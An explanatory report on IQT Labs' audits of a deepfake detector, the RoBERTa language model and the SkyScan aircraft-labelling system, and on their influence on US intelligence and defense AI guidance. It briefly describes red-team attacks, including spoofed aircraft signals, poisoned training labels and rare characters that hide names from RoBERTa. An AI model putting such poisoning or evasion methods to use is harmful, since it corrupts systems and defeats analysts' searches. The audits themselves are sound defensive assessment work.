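# IQT Labs and how US intelligence and defense agencies assess AI systems

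## IQT Labs and the official guidance it set out to apply

IQT Labs is the applied-research group of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that the CIA set up in 1999 to bring commercial technology to US national security agencies. Between June 2021 and January 2023, the group audited three AI tools, using a set of ethics questions that the US intelligence community had issued in 2020 as its guide, and published a report on each. An AI audit here means a structured examination of an AI system against stated questions or criteria, ending in a report. It is one form of AI assurance, the wider work of giving grounds for trusting, limiting or rejecting an AI system for a given use. US intelligence and defense agencies now do a lot of this work themselves. It is less clear how much IQT Labs influenced them, partly because In-Q-Tel gives most of its advice in private.

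### In-Q-Tel and its laboratory

In-Q-Tel is legally a 501(c)(3) charity separate from the CIA, but most of its money is public. According to the journalist Erik German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, it receives around $100 million of taxpayers' money a year and has roughly $1 billion in assets. The list of partners on In-Q-Tel's *our history* page starts with the CIA and includes the NSA, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, several military commands and, more recently, the Army and the Navy. In-Q-Tel usually backs a young company in one of two ways. It either pays between $500,000 and $3 million under an agreement to develop and license technology for national security users, or buys equity, typically for $250,000 to $500,000. Both give it a small stake and an observer's seat on the board. Its best-known early investments include the data-analysis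 company Palantir and Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth.

The sums are modest by venture capital standards, and part of what In-Q-Tel offers is scrutiny by its own technical staff, who examine a company before it invests. German quotes a chief executive who told an Air Force researcher in 2004 that "a bunch of PhDs" sat in the office for two or three months, asking questions that no commercial customer had asked. In-Q-Tel therefore routinely evaluates other people's technology for the government. IQT Labs also publishes its evaluations, which is unusual for In-Q-Tel.

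In *Technology Ahead of the Startup*, IQT Labs describes itself as a "collective" of technologists, engineers and data scientists who pick out the parts of national security problems that they can tackle quickly and release as open source. Ari Chadda's *A Practitioner's Perspective* (2023), a set of slides from IQT Labs, lists "unclassified proxy problems" among the group's specialties. A proxy problem is a public stand-in that contains no secret data but is close enough to an agency's real problem to teach something about it. SkyScan, one of the three audited tools, illustrates the idea. It pairs a camera with a radio receiver that picks up the signals aircraft broadcast about themselves, and uses the two to collect labeled aircraft pictures for training image-recognition models. This work requires no security clearance, but an agency that wants to identify aircraft in its own imagery presumably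 faces a related task.

Working in the open let IQT Labs publish its findings in detail, but it also kept the audits away from the systems that agencies use. IQT Labs audited a publicly available language model and two tools it had built itself, SkyScan and a prototype deepfake detector. In-Q-Tel did not present any of them as a system that agencies were using. An agency could therefore use an audit to learn about problems with a kind of tool, or to learn a way of working, but the audit was not in itself an assessment of anything the agency ran.

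### The framework of 2020

The questions that guided the audits come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), or IC AI Ethics Framework, is dated June 2020. ODNI released it on 23 July, along with a set of ethical principles it was meant to put into practice. According to ODNI's announcement, *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), data scientists and privacy and civil liberties officers from the intelligence community developed the framework together, and the director, then John Ratcliffe, approved it.

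After a short introduction, the framework has ten sections, covering the purpose and risks of a system, the law governing it and its data, human judgment and accountability, undesired bias, testing, version control, documentation, explainability, periodic review, and stewardship after deployment. Nearly all of the text is questions for the people who buy, build or use AI. In the section on purpose, ODNI asks how false positives and false negatives could affect the mission and the people under analysis. In the section on testing, it asks whether anyone has tested for security threats at each level of the system, from the ordinary software up to the model. In the section on stewardship, it asks who receives the complaint if someone believes that an AI system no longer meets the framework, and whether the recipient can stop the system's use.

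Intelligence agencies build some biases into their systems on purpose, because they want the systems to focus on foreign targets and minimize information about US persons. ODNI therefore addresses only "undesired bias", which it defines as bias that could undermine the validity of analysis, harm individuals or impinge on civil liberties. ODNI then asks readers to decide "how much and what kind of bias, if any, are you willing to accept".

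ODNI describes the framework as "not a checklist" and as a "living document", for use alongside each agency's own procedures. The text on the intelligence community's website is still version 1.0. The framework sets no pass mark and no penalty. Congress has since required the director to keep up-to-date rules on how the agencies acquire and use AI, and those rules must follow ODNI's ethics guidance, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. This requirement does not set a standard for judging whether a particular model is good enough. More formal documents now accompany the framework, including ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a community-wide directive dated 17 January 2025 that the new administration soon amended. ODNI's index page *AI Ethics* still lists the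 framework first, above a later governance framework for national security and interim guidance on foundation models (large general-purpose models). A sister page, ODNI's *SI Ethics*, lists the same four entries but replaces "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", without explanation.

### What the framework left open

Andrea Brennen, writing as deputy director of IQT Labs, looked back on the three audits in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*. She wrote that they were meant to address a gap in the framework, whose section on bias specifies neither how to test a model for bias nor when an auditor should treat bias as a significant risk.

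A hypothetical example shows why both matter. Suppose a deepfake detector wrongly flags 10 out of 200 real videos. Its false positive rate, the share of real videos that it calls deepfakes, is 5 percent. If we split the videos into two groups of 100 by the ethnicity of the person on screen, 2 of the errors might fall in one group and 8 in the other. The detector would then be four times as likely to flag a real video of someone in the second group. One team might answer ODNI's question about biased outcomes by checking that the results look equally accurate for men and women. Another might compare false positive rates by ethnicity. Both could say in good faith that they had evaluated the tool for bias, but only the second would have found the problem. Even that team would find no rule in the framework on whether a fourfold difference is too much.

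ODNI left thresholds out because its framework has to cover everything from routine office tasks to highly sensitive analysis, and an error rate that is harmless in one could be intolerable in the other. It is sensible to leave the figure to managers who know the use. That reasoning is less convincing for the missing tests, because managers could still have chosen freely from a set of worked measures. When ODNI released the framework, its civil liberties officer, Ben Huebner, said it would provide "a consistent approach". Asking everyone the same questions does achieve that up to a point, but people can still put very different amounts of work into answering them.

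IQT Labs set up its AI assurance initiative in the spring of 2021 to supply what Brennen calls "a pragmatic approach" to auditing, developed on real tools. The same year, it worked with BNH.ai, a law firm that specializes in AI liability, to collect 169 failures of AI systems dating from 1988 to 2021. *AI Assurance*, Brennen and Ashley's account of the first audit, reports that 95 percent were unintentional, caused by too little testing, bad design or misread output rather than by an attack. The sample came from news coverage, which Brennen and Ashley acknowledge catches only a fraction of failures, so the figure is not a reliable rate for AI failures in general. It does help explain why the audits looked beyond security and also examined each tool's ethics, bias and user experience.

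The initiative applied only part of the framework. Brennen and Ashley had about three months for the first audit, from July to September 2021, and judged that too short to answer every question rigorously. They used four of the ten sections (purpose, human judgment, bias and testing) and left out law, version control, documentation, explainability, periodic review and stewardship. They tried to turn the chosen sections' questions into steps an auditor could carry out. For bias, IQT Labs and the law firm chose measures such as the adverse impact ratio, which compares how often a detector flags faces from a protected group and from a control group. Such a measure could serve as the missing test. A threshold is harder to reuse from one tool to another, for the reason ODNI's own approach implies.

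As the third audit was ending, a civilian agency issued a second piece of official guidance. On 26 January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which groups AI risk management under four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there, Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. On a web page it has since updated, NIST (2022) also offers a companion Playbook of suggested actions and references, first issued in complete form in March 2023. Both are voluntary, and an organization may follow as many or as few of the suggestions as it likes. The finished AI RMF came out too late to guide the three audits, though the complete Playbook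 could draw on them.

### After the third audit

In-Q-Tel's *IQT Labs Releases Audit Report of SkyScan* describes the SkyScan report as the company's third assurance audit under the framework. No fourth has turned up in public. Incident response slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), hosted by NIST, include the same three case studies under "AI Red-Teaming", which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or to break into it.

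The people involved moved on to related work. *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2023) proposed trusted bodies that would run standing tests on AI models, and by 2026 In-Q-Tel was offering tabletop exercises in which participants role-play their response to a scripted AI failure. IQT Labs was still active in December 2025, when a CIA journal published *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues), about people and AI working together in war games. The lead author is the same Andrea Brennen, despite the different spelling. IQT Labs ran the project jointly with the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation, so it was still working with its most important partner nearly three years after the last audit, though on a different subject.

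In-Q-Tel, the parent of IQT Labs, has since changed course. In March 2026 Defense One (2026) relayed a Politico report that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wanted to bring In-Q-Tel under ODNI's management. Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) reported that in May chief executive Steve Bowsher announced a turn to fewer and larger investments in areas such as autonomy, contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) and critical infrastructure. About a dozen of its roughly 180 staff were laid off or left. In-Q-Tel titled its own notice "IQT restructures for greater speed and agility". A short digest of the notice in Distill Intelligence's *Latest In-Q-Tel News & Updates* mentions new "missions" with named leads, but not IQT Labs. Later in the year, Bowsher's *Preparing America For The New Era Of Forward-Deployed Conflict*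 described the new direction at length, covering drones, battlefield manufacturing and AI at the front line, but not AI audits or AI assurance. This is weak evidence about the fate of a small research group, but it does suggest that auditing is not what In-Q-Tel now wants to be known for.

In October 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel will do technology scouting and "technical due diligence" in six priority areas, including hypersonic weapons and applied AI, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026). The department will find military sponsors for technologies that pass. The benchmark for the first twelve months is to get validated prototypes into field evaluations with combatant commands. Such due diligence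 checks whether a company's technology works and suits the need. It could include the kind of questions IQT Labs asked about its three tools, about who bears the consequences of errors and what users will misunderstand, but the announcement doesn't mention these questions and its emphasis is entirely on speed.

### Four degrees of influence

"Influence" can mean several things here, and each needs different evidence. The weakest form is citation, where a government document or a course reading list names one of the audits. This shows little more than that someone knew of the work and thought it worth mentioning. Being taught is a stronger form, since an instructor has to spend time on the material and students may use it in their jobs.

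Saying that an agency adopted IQT Labs' method is a stronger claim. An agency that checks error rates group by group and attacks its own software is doing what IQT Labs did, but it may have taken those practices from the ODNI framework, from NIST or from common practice in the field. The resemblance is evidence of influence only if a document, a person or an unusual detail of the method links the two. The strongest degree of influence is changing a decision, where an agency bought, restricted, repaired or dropped an AI system because of what an audit found or because it used the audit's method. Influence doesn't have to pass through these degrees in order, since a briefing could change a purchase without leading to any citations.

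That possibility is serious with In-Q-Tel. Bowsher, in *Seven Questions About the Future of IQT*, says that agencies trust the firm to judge whether a start-up is stable enough to depend on for years and whether its product can be adapted to their missions. In-Q-Tel looks into about a thousand companies a year, German reports, and writes up its research for the agencies even on companies it does not back. Bowsher recalled a CIA science director who valued the firm because it meant "no surprises," since In-Q-Tel had already briefed the director on new technologies by the time they came up. Those briefings are not public, and In-Q-Tel does not announce all of its investments. Lessons from the audits may have passed privately from one colleague to another and then to an agency. A thin public record is therefore poor evidence that the audits had no effect on decisions, though it is not evidence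 that they had one.

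## What the three audits did and found

IQT Labs published its audits in enough detail for outsiders to judge their quality. Andrea Brennen, who has a background in human-centered design, and Ryan Ashley, a software engineer who specializes in security, carried out the first between July and September 2021, on the deepfake detector FakeFinder. Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall, the founders of the law firm BNH.AI, advised them. For the second audit, of a language model, the team added two data scientists, an engineer with experience of testing large systems and a specialist in data visualization, according to IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa*. Brennen deliberately kept the scope small so that the work could serve as a model for organizations with limited time and staff.

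The auditors examined each system from four perspectives: ethics (whom it could harm), bias (whether it worked worse for some groups than for others), security (ways to break in), and user experience (what a newcomer would misunderstand). They began each audit by assuming that the system was full of faults and could do real damage, which, Brennen writes, gave them a motive to look for problems that others might miss.

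Nearly all of the 169 failures that IQT Labs and BNH.AI had collected were unintentional, but the mix has probably changed since 2021. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examined a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built on press reports. It linked 89 of them to errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI, and at least 48 to people who had built a system to do harm or misused one. Most of the sampled incidents were still unintentional. MIT's incident tracker now lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the AI systems involved. Hoffmann's count is not directly comparable with the IQT Labs and BNH.AI collection, because it includes harmful uses of AI that works as its makers intended, which a list of AI failures would mostly leave out. Still, an auditor starting today would have reason to pay more attention to misuse than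 IQT Labs did.

### FakeFinder

FakeFinder takes a short video and predicts whether it is a deepfake. It combines six detector models, all built by outside teams, behind one interface that IQT Labs wrote. Five were the top performers in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that Facebook launched in December 2019 and that received more than 35,000 models. The sixth won a separate contest.

The auditors examined the contest's training data and found that, as far as they could tell, every video labeled "fake" was a face swap, in which software puts one person's face onto another person's body and movements. Facebook had not told the contestants this. A detector trained on these examples may not catch other kinds of fake, but neither FakeFinder's documentation nor its screen warned users of that. An analyst could therefore upload a video faked by another method, get a reassuring result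 and believe it.

Brennen later wrote that the models "failed to find other kinds of deepfakes", which goes further than the original finding. In *What happened when we audited a deepfake detection tool called FakeFinder* (2021), Brennen and Ashley said only that they could not characterize which other fakes the models would catch, because Facebook had not explained how it chose the fakes in its test set. Either way, the user does not know what a "real" verdict covers. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared six public tools and noted that evaluations of the ones practitioners use remain scarce.

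For the ethics part, the auditors imagined an intelligence analyst sifting through found videos. In *An "ethical matrix" for FakeFinder*, Brennen and Ashley describe filling in a table that Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn had proposed, with a row for each group the tool might affect and columns for autonomy, well-being and justice. Their first version had six rows, including one for the people in the training videos. They showed it to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, all with no connection to FakeFinder. They then drew a second table that focused on false positives and false negatives and added rows for media consumers and people who make videos. One resulting recommendation was that an organization should decide in advance how confident a prediction has to be before anyone may act on it.

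The security part addressed ODNI's question about whether anyone had tested the AI at every level. *A deep dive into the cybersecurity portion of our FakeFinder audit* describes how Ashley and Brennen listed the outside software libraries that FakeFinder relied on and checked them against databases of known flaws. Ashley then reviewed the source code by hand and found the worst problem, a fault in the handling of uploaded files that could let a stranger take over the system. The developers had also left on a debugging feature that exposed the detector models. These software mistakes are common in prototypes, and an audit of the models alone would have missed them. The auditors also considered feeding FakeFinder malformed video to see what broke, but they found no suitable tools and had no time to write their own.

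### The bias tests and the factor of six

BNH.AI ran the bias tests on two of the six detectors, Selimsef and NTech, using a sample of the contest's preview data, which contained about 5,000 videos. The videos had no demographic labels, so the auditors labeled the people in them by eye as East Asian, Black, South Asian or White, and as female or male. In *Do deepfakes discriminate?*, Brennen and Ashley call the labeled sample small but do not give its size, and they acknowledge that their labeling may have introduced bias. They also found no precedent for labeling face swaps, where the face comes from one person and the body from another. They tried labeling by face and by body for Selimsef, got similar results, and used only faces for NTech.

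The firm chose three kinds of test:

- The adverse impact ratio divides the share of videos that the detector flags in the protected group by the share in the control group (here White faces, or men).
- Differential validity compares accuracy and error rates between the groups, again by dividing one by the other.
- Statistical significance tests ask whether a difference in the detector's average scores is larger than chance would readily produce.

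For the ratios, BNH.AI borrowed the four-fifths rule from US discrimination law, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Hall and Burt (2022), in *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, a set of slides with the same title as the blog post, also treat anything above 1.25 as out of range. They give these results, which match those that Brennen and Ashley report for NTech:

| Comparison | Adverse impact ratio | False positive ratio | False negative ratio |
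|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to White | 1.004 | 6.438 | 0.394 |
| Black to White | 0.821 | 0 | 3.488 |
| South Asian to White | 0.694 | 0 | 0 |
| Women to men | 1.035 | undefined | 2.276 |

The audit's headline figure became 6.438, the ratio of the false positive rate for East Asian faces to the rate for White faces. We can work out both rates because the slides also give the ratio for real videos that the detector correctly passed, which is 0.973. If *w* is the false positive rate for White faces, then (1 − 6.438*w*) / (1 − *w*) = 0.973, so *w* is about 0.005. The detector wrongly flagged roughly 0.5 in 100 real videos with White faces and 3.2 in 100 with East Asian faces.

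Rates this low in a small sample mean very few errors. The detector wrongly flagged no Black or South Asian faces and no men, so the last ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. The published figures would fit one error among White faces and one among East Asian faces, for instance 1 in 206 and 1 in 32, though they would also fit larger numbers. If there was only one error in each of these two groups, a second error on an East Asian face would have doubled the ratio to almost 13, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. The ratio also seems to come from the training data rather than from videos that were new to the detector. It is a reason to run a larger test, but not a good estimate of how much worse the detector treats East Asian faces.

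The adverse impact ratio has a different weakness, which is that it comes from areas such as lending, where two groups of applicants might reasonably expect similar approval rates, whereas a deepfake detector should flag whatever share of the videos is fake. Only South Asian faces fell below 0.8, and their error ratios of zero mean that the detector made no mistakes on them. It flagged a smaller share of these videos because a smaller share were fake. Brennen and Ashley suspected that there were too few examples, which may be why the proportions were uneven.

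The result for Black faces got less attention but looks better supported. By the same kind of arithmetic, NTech missed about 2 in 100 fakes with White faces and about 7 in 100 with Black faces. On test data, the scores it gave to fakes differed by 10.67 percent between the two groups, a gap that Brennen and Ashley call problematic. Facebook's own researchers also found, in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), that all five winning detectors struggled to identify fakes of people with darker skin. For an intelligence agency this is arguably the worse failure, since a forger who knew about it could exploit it. Yet IQT Labs went on quoting the factor of six. *Finding Deepfakes*, by Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues (2025), repeats it in a military journal without the sample size. The paper also usefully argues that an uneven error rate matters to an agency even if it has no legal duty to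 the people in the videos, because an analyst who doesn't know about it will trust the tool where it is least reliable.

### RoBERTa

RoBERTa is a language model that Facebook released in 2019. It is a component for other software, so the auditors had to imagine a use for it. They pictured an analyst who wants a list of everyone named in a pile of documents, a task called named entity recognition. A model that found English names but missed Russian or Arabic ones would leave gaps in the list.

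For *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, Calix and Ben-Joseph took 13 classic English-language novels, including *The Great Gatsby*, in which the characters' names were already marked. They replaced those names at random with names from another language, so that Anne of Green Gables might become Ольга, and ran a multilingual version of RoBERTa on the result. They then measured recall, the share of the names that the model found, and divided it by the recall for English names. Only the names changed, so any drop in recall had to come from them. The test is also easy to repeat in a new language.

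They expected to find bias, but their first tests, in more than a dozen languages, found none that met the four-fifths rule. They then found it with Saisiyat, a language spoken by a small community in Taiwan and absent from the model's training data. Calix and Ben-Joseph suspected that the model relied more on typical name fragments than on context, so they attached fragments to names from other languages. Adding "son", as in "Sofíason", improved recall, while adding a string of unusual characters from written Saisiyat lowered it significantly for most languages. Someone posting on social media could add such characters to a name to hide it from an automated search.

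The finding of no bias depends heavily on the threshold. Calix and Ben-Joseph chose the four-fifths rule because they thought other researchers were too quick to call small variations bias. If the model found 90 of 100 English names and 73 of 100 Arabic ones, for example, the ratio would be 0.81 and the model would pass, although an analyst would miss 27 of the Arabic names and only 10 of the English ones. Comparing error rates, as BNH.AI did for FakeFinder, would give a ratio of 2.7, and the model would fail. So "no significant bias" means only that no widely spoken language they tried fell a fifth or more below English.

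They also had a related model complete the sentence "<name> is carefully holding a ______" and used a second model to score how positive the completed sentence sounded. Without any added characters, the average score was negative for Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic names. With the Saisiyat string attached, it was negative for every language except Indonesian. IQT Labs (2022) presents this as a tendency in RoBERTa to give rare names a negative sentiment. The test cannot quite establish that, because the names themselves affect the second model's scores, as do the words RoBERTa filled in.

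Ashley found the security flaw by accident. RoBERTa has no interface of its own, so Ashley examined Jupyter Notebook, a free program that data scientists often use to run such models. In April 2022, Ashley made a mistake while trying to reproduce a known attack on Jupyter and noticed that it left hidden files out of its listings but still returned them to a user who requested them by name. In a second post titled *Interrogating RoBERTa*, IQT Labs describes what happened next as a guide for other teams. Ashley spent a week confirming the flaw and then privately told Jupyter's developers, who also found it in a sister product. Ashley wrote the fix with their advice, and IQT Labs did not disclose the flaw publicly until the fix was released. The process took seven weeks.

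Outside records confirm this result. PT Security's *PT-2022-19488* (2022) credits the discovery of the flaw to an account named "Rashley-Iqt". The records also describe the flaw as less alarming than IQT Labs does when it mentions millions of users. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-29238* (2022) rates the severity at 4.3, or medium, and describes the impact as relatively low, because an attacker would already need authorized access to the notebook, and that access usually lets them open the same files. The audit led directly to the flaw's repair.

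The ethics part went worst. The auditors searched the AI Incident Database for past failures of language models and built another ethical matrix from them. But they had no real user or purpose to consider, so they could not say how likely a harm was or how much it would matter. Brennen compared the exercise to assessing "the ethical implications of a hammer" and concluded that the team would probably audit only complete tools and systems in future.

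### SkyScan

The third audit, which ended in January 2023 and led to a report that May, examined SkyScan, an IQT Labs system that automatically labels pictures of aircraft. This saves a lot of work, but no one checks the labels. An attacker could transmit a false signal to make SkyScan mislabel a photograph, and a model trained on enough mislabeled photographs would learn the mistake.

In-Q-Tel reports that the team designed and carried out ten attacks. Some faked the GPS or aircraft signals that SkyScan receives, while others corrupted the training data or tried to fool the finished model. One, which the team called "Model-in-the-Middle", adapted a classic security attack in which an intruder intercepts and alters communications between two parties. The auditors sorted the hardware risks into technical, mechanical and architectural. Several attacks depended on both hardware and software.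 Brennen credits these to two team members, one of whom had significant hardware expertise, and a team of data scientists would probably not have tried them.

Bias also meant something different here because the pictures show aircraft, not people. The auditors asked how SkyScan's data collection might skew a model trained on the data. A camera near a commercial airport, for example, would photograph many airliners and few military jets, and an aircraft that broadcast no signal would get no label. Military jets and unlabeled aircraft may be the ones an intelligence agency most wants to recognize.

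### How far the findings carry

Case reports like these can prove that a fault exists, however small the team or short the schedule. One successful attack shows that an attack is possible, and a look at the training data can show that a detector does less than its name suggests. Claims about how common a fault is, or that none exists, need much more testing, and the bias results show how unreliable such claims can be without it.

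Chadda and colleagues acknowledge that IQT Labs applied each audit only once, to a single system, over several months. The audits therefore don't show whether the recommended repairs worked, or whether a second team would have found the same problems. IQT Labs also built two of the three systems. Hall and Burt's slides define an audit as the work of independent parties. FakeFinder's audit did not meet that definition, although Hall and Burt's own firm supplied an outside view of the bias. I doubt independence would have changed much in this case, because the auditors published embarrassing faults in their colleagues' work. It would matter more for a product that somebody was trying to sell. The audit of RoBERTa, which Facebook built, came closest to a third-party audit, but it assessed the model for an imaginary use.

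None of the audits had an overall pass mark. The four-fifths rule served as the threshold for bias, but there was no comparable threshold for judging whether FakeFinder as a whole was fit for use. Chadda and colleagues think any particular threshold of "good enough" is hard to defend for most questions of AI assurance. Hall and Burt warn that audits without clear standards often turn into marketing.

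The team answered complaints about thoroughness by saying that people will actually carry out a limited audit. There are more than 7,000 languages, and no company under pressure to release a product will test them all. Ashley likes to paraphrase a remark attributed to the programmer Jamie Zawinski, that half a solution that reaches half the people is better than a complete one that never leaves the lab. That is a good reason not to require testing in every language, but a poor excuse for publishing a ratio without the error counts behind it, which the auditors already had.

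### Five lessons

Brennen drew five lessons from the audits in 2023. The first is to avoid "model groupthink" by including people other than data scientists, who tend to think well of models, and by encouraging everyone to be suspicious. The SkyScan audit is the best evidence for this lesson. The second is to audit a particular use of a model and not just the model, because risk depends on the consequences of an error as well as its frequency, and the consequences are unknown until the model has an intended use. The team learned this from difficulties in the RoBERTa audit.

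The third lesson is to test more than accuracy. FakeFinder's detectors had won a contest on accuracy but still made uneven errors. That finding holds despite the doubts about the factor of six, because Facebook's researchers also found uneven performance. The fourth lesson is to look for weaknesses in all the software and equipment around a model, since attackers usually take the easiest way in. All three audits support this lesson, and it is probably the safest of the five to apply elsewhere.

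The last recommendation is to look for a model's blind spots from the point of view of a busy user, who will not investigate the training data. Fixing the problem can take very little work. Brennen thinks the gap in FakeFinder's training would not have been a concern if its makers had labeled it a face swap detector, ideally on the screen where the result appears.

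## Where the audits were cited, taught and turned into repeatable tests

The audits' clearest mark on official guidance is one line in a reading list. NIST's Playbook divides the four functions of the AI RMF into 72 subcategories and gives each one suggested actions and references. In NIST's *Measure*, the RoBERTa audit comes last of thirteen references under Measure 2.2. NIST's *Govern*, NIST's *Map* and NIST's *Manage* list nothing by IQT Labs, and the FakeFinder and SkyScan audits do not appear anywhere in the Playbook. The IC AI Ethics Framework appears far more often:

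| Playbook function | Subcategories | Subcategories listing an IQT Labs audit | Subcategories listing the IC AI Ethics Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| Map | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Measure | 22 | 1 | 19 |
| Manage | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 72 | 1 | 39 |

The count covers only the Playbook. Intelligence, defense or audit-office documents may cite the audits too, and some of those documents are not public.

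### What the citation is worth

NIST lists the RoBERTa audit under Measure 2.2, which is an odd place for it. Under that measure, evaluations involving human subjects should protect those people and represent the relevant population, and most of its references are about consent and research ethics. The audit used old novels with the names swapped and had no human subjects. It does fit the part about representing a population, where NIST suggests breaking results down by groups such as ethnicity and region. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, would be a more natural place. There, NIST advises organizations to look at false positive and false negative rates and to define how large a difference between groups is acceptable. NIST does not list the audit there or under security, although the audit had led to the repair of a real flaw.

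Getting onto the list was not hard. Before the Playbook's first full release, NIST invited anyone to propose resources by email, asked mainly that they be publicly available, and warned that naming a commercial entity or its materials did not imply endorsement. The first round of comments closed in September 2022, three months before the audit came out, so someone probably proposed or noticed it later. The entry shows that NIST thought the audit worth reading, but not that NIST changed its advice in response. NIST is in any case a civilian agency, and its Playbook is voluntary.

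The reading lists suggest how the audit might have reached NIST. Patrick Hall and Andrew Burt of BNH.AI, who advised on the first audit, wrote NIST's 2022 publication on identifying and managing bias in AI with four others. The Playbook lists that publication and six other works by one or both of them, spread across all four functions. Its entry for the RoBERTa audit also names BNH.AI as a co-author. NIST evidently knew the firm's work well, and someone at the firm may have passed the audit on, although NIST does not record who proposed it. If NIST's advice on testing for bias resembles IQT Labs' tests, one explanation is that Hall and Burt contributed to both.

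ODNI's framework is another common source. Govern 1.7, on retiring AI systems, includes the question of who will handle the complaint if someone believes that the AI "no longer meets this ethical framework". The question also appears in Measure 3.2. NIST evidently took it from ODNI, because the Playbook is not an ethical framework, while ODNI's document is one and contains the same question. IQT Labs had also started from ODNI's questions, so its audits and NIST's advice would probably look alike even if nobody at NIST had read an audit. NIST lists an accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, more often than it lists ODNI's. That framework dates from June 2021, the month before IQT Labs began work on FakeFinder.

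Brennen's first lesson from the audits was to avoid "model groupthink", and NIST's Govern 4.1 similarly recommends model audits and red-teaming to reduce groupthink, but the similarity doesn't show that NIST drew on the audits. NIST connects its advice to "effective challenge", the practice of having a model's design questioned by experts with enough standing to get it changed. US bank regulators were already asking for this in 2011, in guidance that NIST cites in the same place, so IQT Labs and NIST could both have taken the idea from banking.

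### A deepfake exercise for military officers

The link is much firmer at the National Defense University, whose College of Information and Cyberspace ran a tabletop exercise called Deepfake Incident Response in September 2023. In-Q-Tel designed the exercise with Luminos.Law (formerly BNH.AI) and based it on the FakeFinder audit. The college's students are mostly at the level of lieutenant colonel or colonel, or the civilian equivalent, and many will go on to jobs in which they buy AI systems or are responsible for their results.

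Brennan and colleagues describe how the participants spent more than 90 minutes playing the AI incident response team of a US intelligence agency. Their roles were data scientist, senior analyst, legal and privacy adviser, communications officer, information security officer, foreign liaison officer and deputy director. In the story, the agency's analysts had used a tool called FakeFinder to judge whether a politically explosive video was genuine. A character who had tested the tool on his own videos then reported to the team that it was faulty. A moderator added plot twists until a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seemed imminent.

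Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, who had worked in Air Force intelligence for 20 years, played the senior analyst. Pagano-Wallace distrusted FakeFinder from the start, tried to keep the agency's stated confidence in the video at medium or low while human analysts checked it, and wanted any mistake to count as a failure of the tool and not of the analysts. That last aim led to a conflict with the data scientist. Commander Hermie Mendoza, as deputy director, wanted to leave blame until later so that people would speak frankly and find the cause. The team argued about the danger of holding the video back, decided to go ahead with the intelligence, and was wrong. The president's senior adviser rebuked them sharply.

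The team apparently mistook a fake video for a real one, since Pagano-Wallace recalls trying to make the deputy director less certain that the video was real. The article gives the factor of six as the basis for the scenario, but that figure concerns the opposite error, mistaking a real video for a fake. The exercise is closer to the audit's less publicized results on missed fakes, which are probably more useful for an intelligence officer to think about.

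It also suggests that warnings have limits. The team had heard that the tool might be faulty, and one of its most experienced members believed the warning, but under time pressure the team did not act on it. The FakeFinder auditors' advice to set a minimum confidence level in advance might have helped this team more than another reason to be suspicious.

There is little evidence that the exercise worked. The evidence is an article by the exercise's designer, a faculty member and two of the students, Pagano-Wallace and Mendoza, and nobody measured whether the students later treated AI tools differently. Some of their caution came from other sources, since the class had already read a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, and Pagano-Wallace had learned about the problems of facial recognition, mostly from podcasts. Pagano-Wallace concluded that intelligence professionals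 need to know how their tools are developed, and that an assessment needs the same clear caveats whether its source is an AI system or a traditional one. Mendoza worried that people come to trust a tool by using it repeatedly, which makes it harder for an organization to confront the tool's failures.

In-Q-Tel had previously run the exercise with people from the intelligence community. Those sessions are more relevant to how intelligence agencies assess AI, but Brennan and colleagues do not give the agencies, the dates or the number of participants. In-Q-Tel taught the audit's findings to intelligence staff as well as military students, which is a stronger form of influence than the NIST citation, but the sessions do not show that anyone changed a procedure afterwards.

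Talks to IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, and to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, are even weaker evidence of adoption. They show only that the work reached influential audiences.

### From one audit to a standing test

The most ambitious attempt to spread the audits' method began with a complaint about how much work they took. Eight people worked on the RoBERTa audit for several months, according to *Is your AI a "Clever Hans"?*, a post by McGregor, Brennen and Hostetler on In-Q-Tel's website. The audit covered four variants of RoBERTa, which people downloaded about 27 million times in a single month of 2023, Chadda and colleagues report. By the time a team finishes an audit like that, developers may have released many new versions of the model. An agency can't learn much about a new version, or about a competitor's model, from an audit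 of an older one.

McGregor and colleagues proposed splitting an audit into a human part and an automated part. People still have to decide which failures matter, such as a model systematically overlooking names from some languages, and turn each concern into data, code and a requirement. A computer can then repeat the test on other models at almost no extra cost. An "evaluation authority" would keep the test and run it for everyone. McGregor and colleagues compared this authority to Underwriters Laboratories, the organization whose "UL Listed" mark appears on electrical goods. When the full paper came out, McGregor and Hostetler were working at the UL Digital Safety Research Institute.

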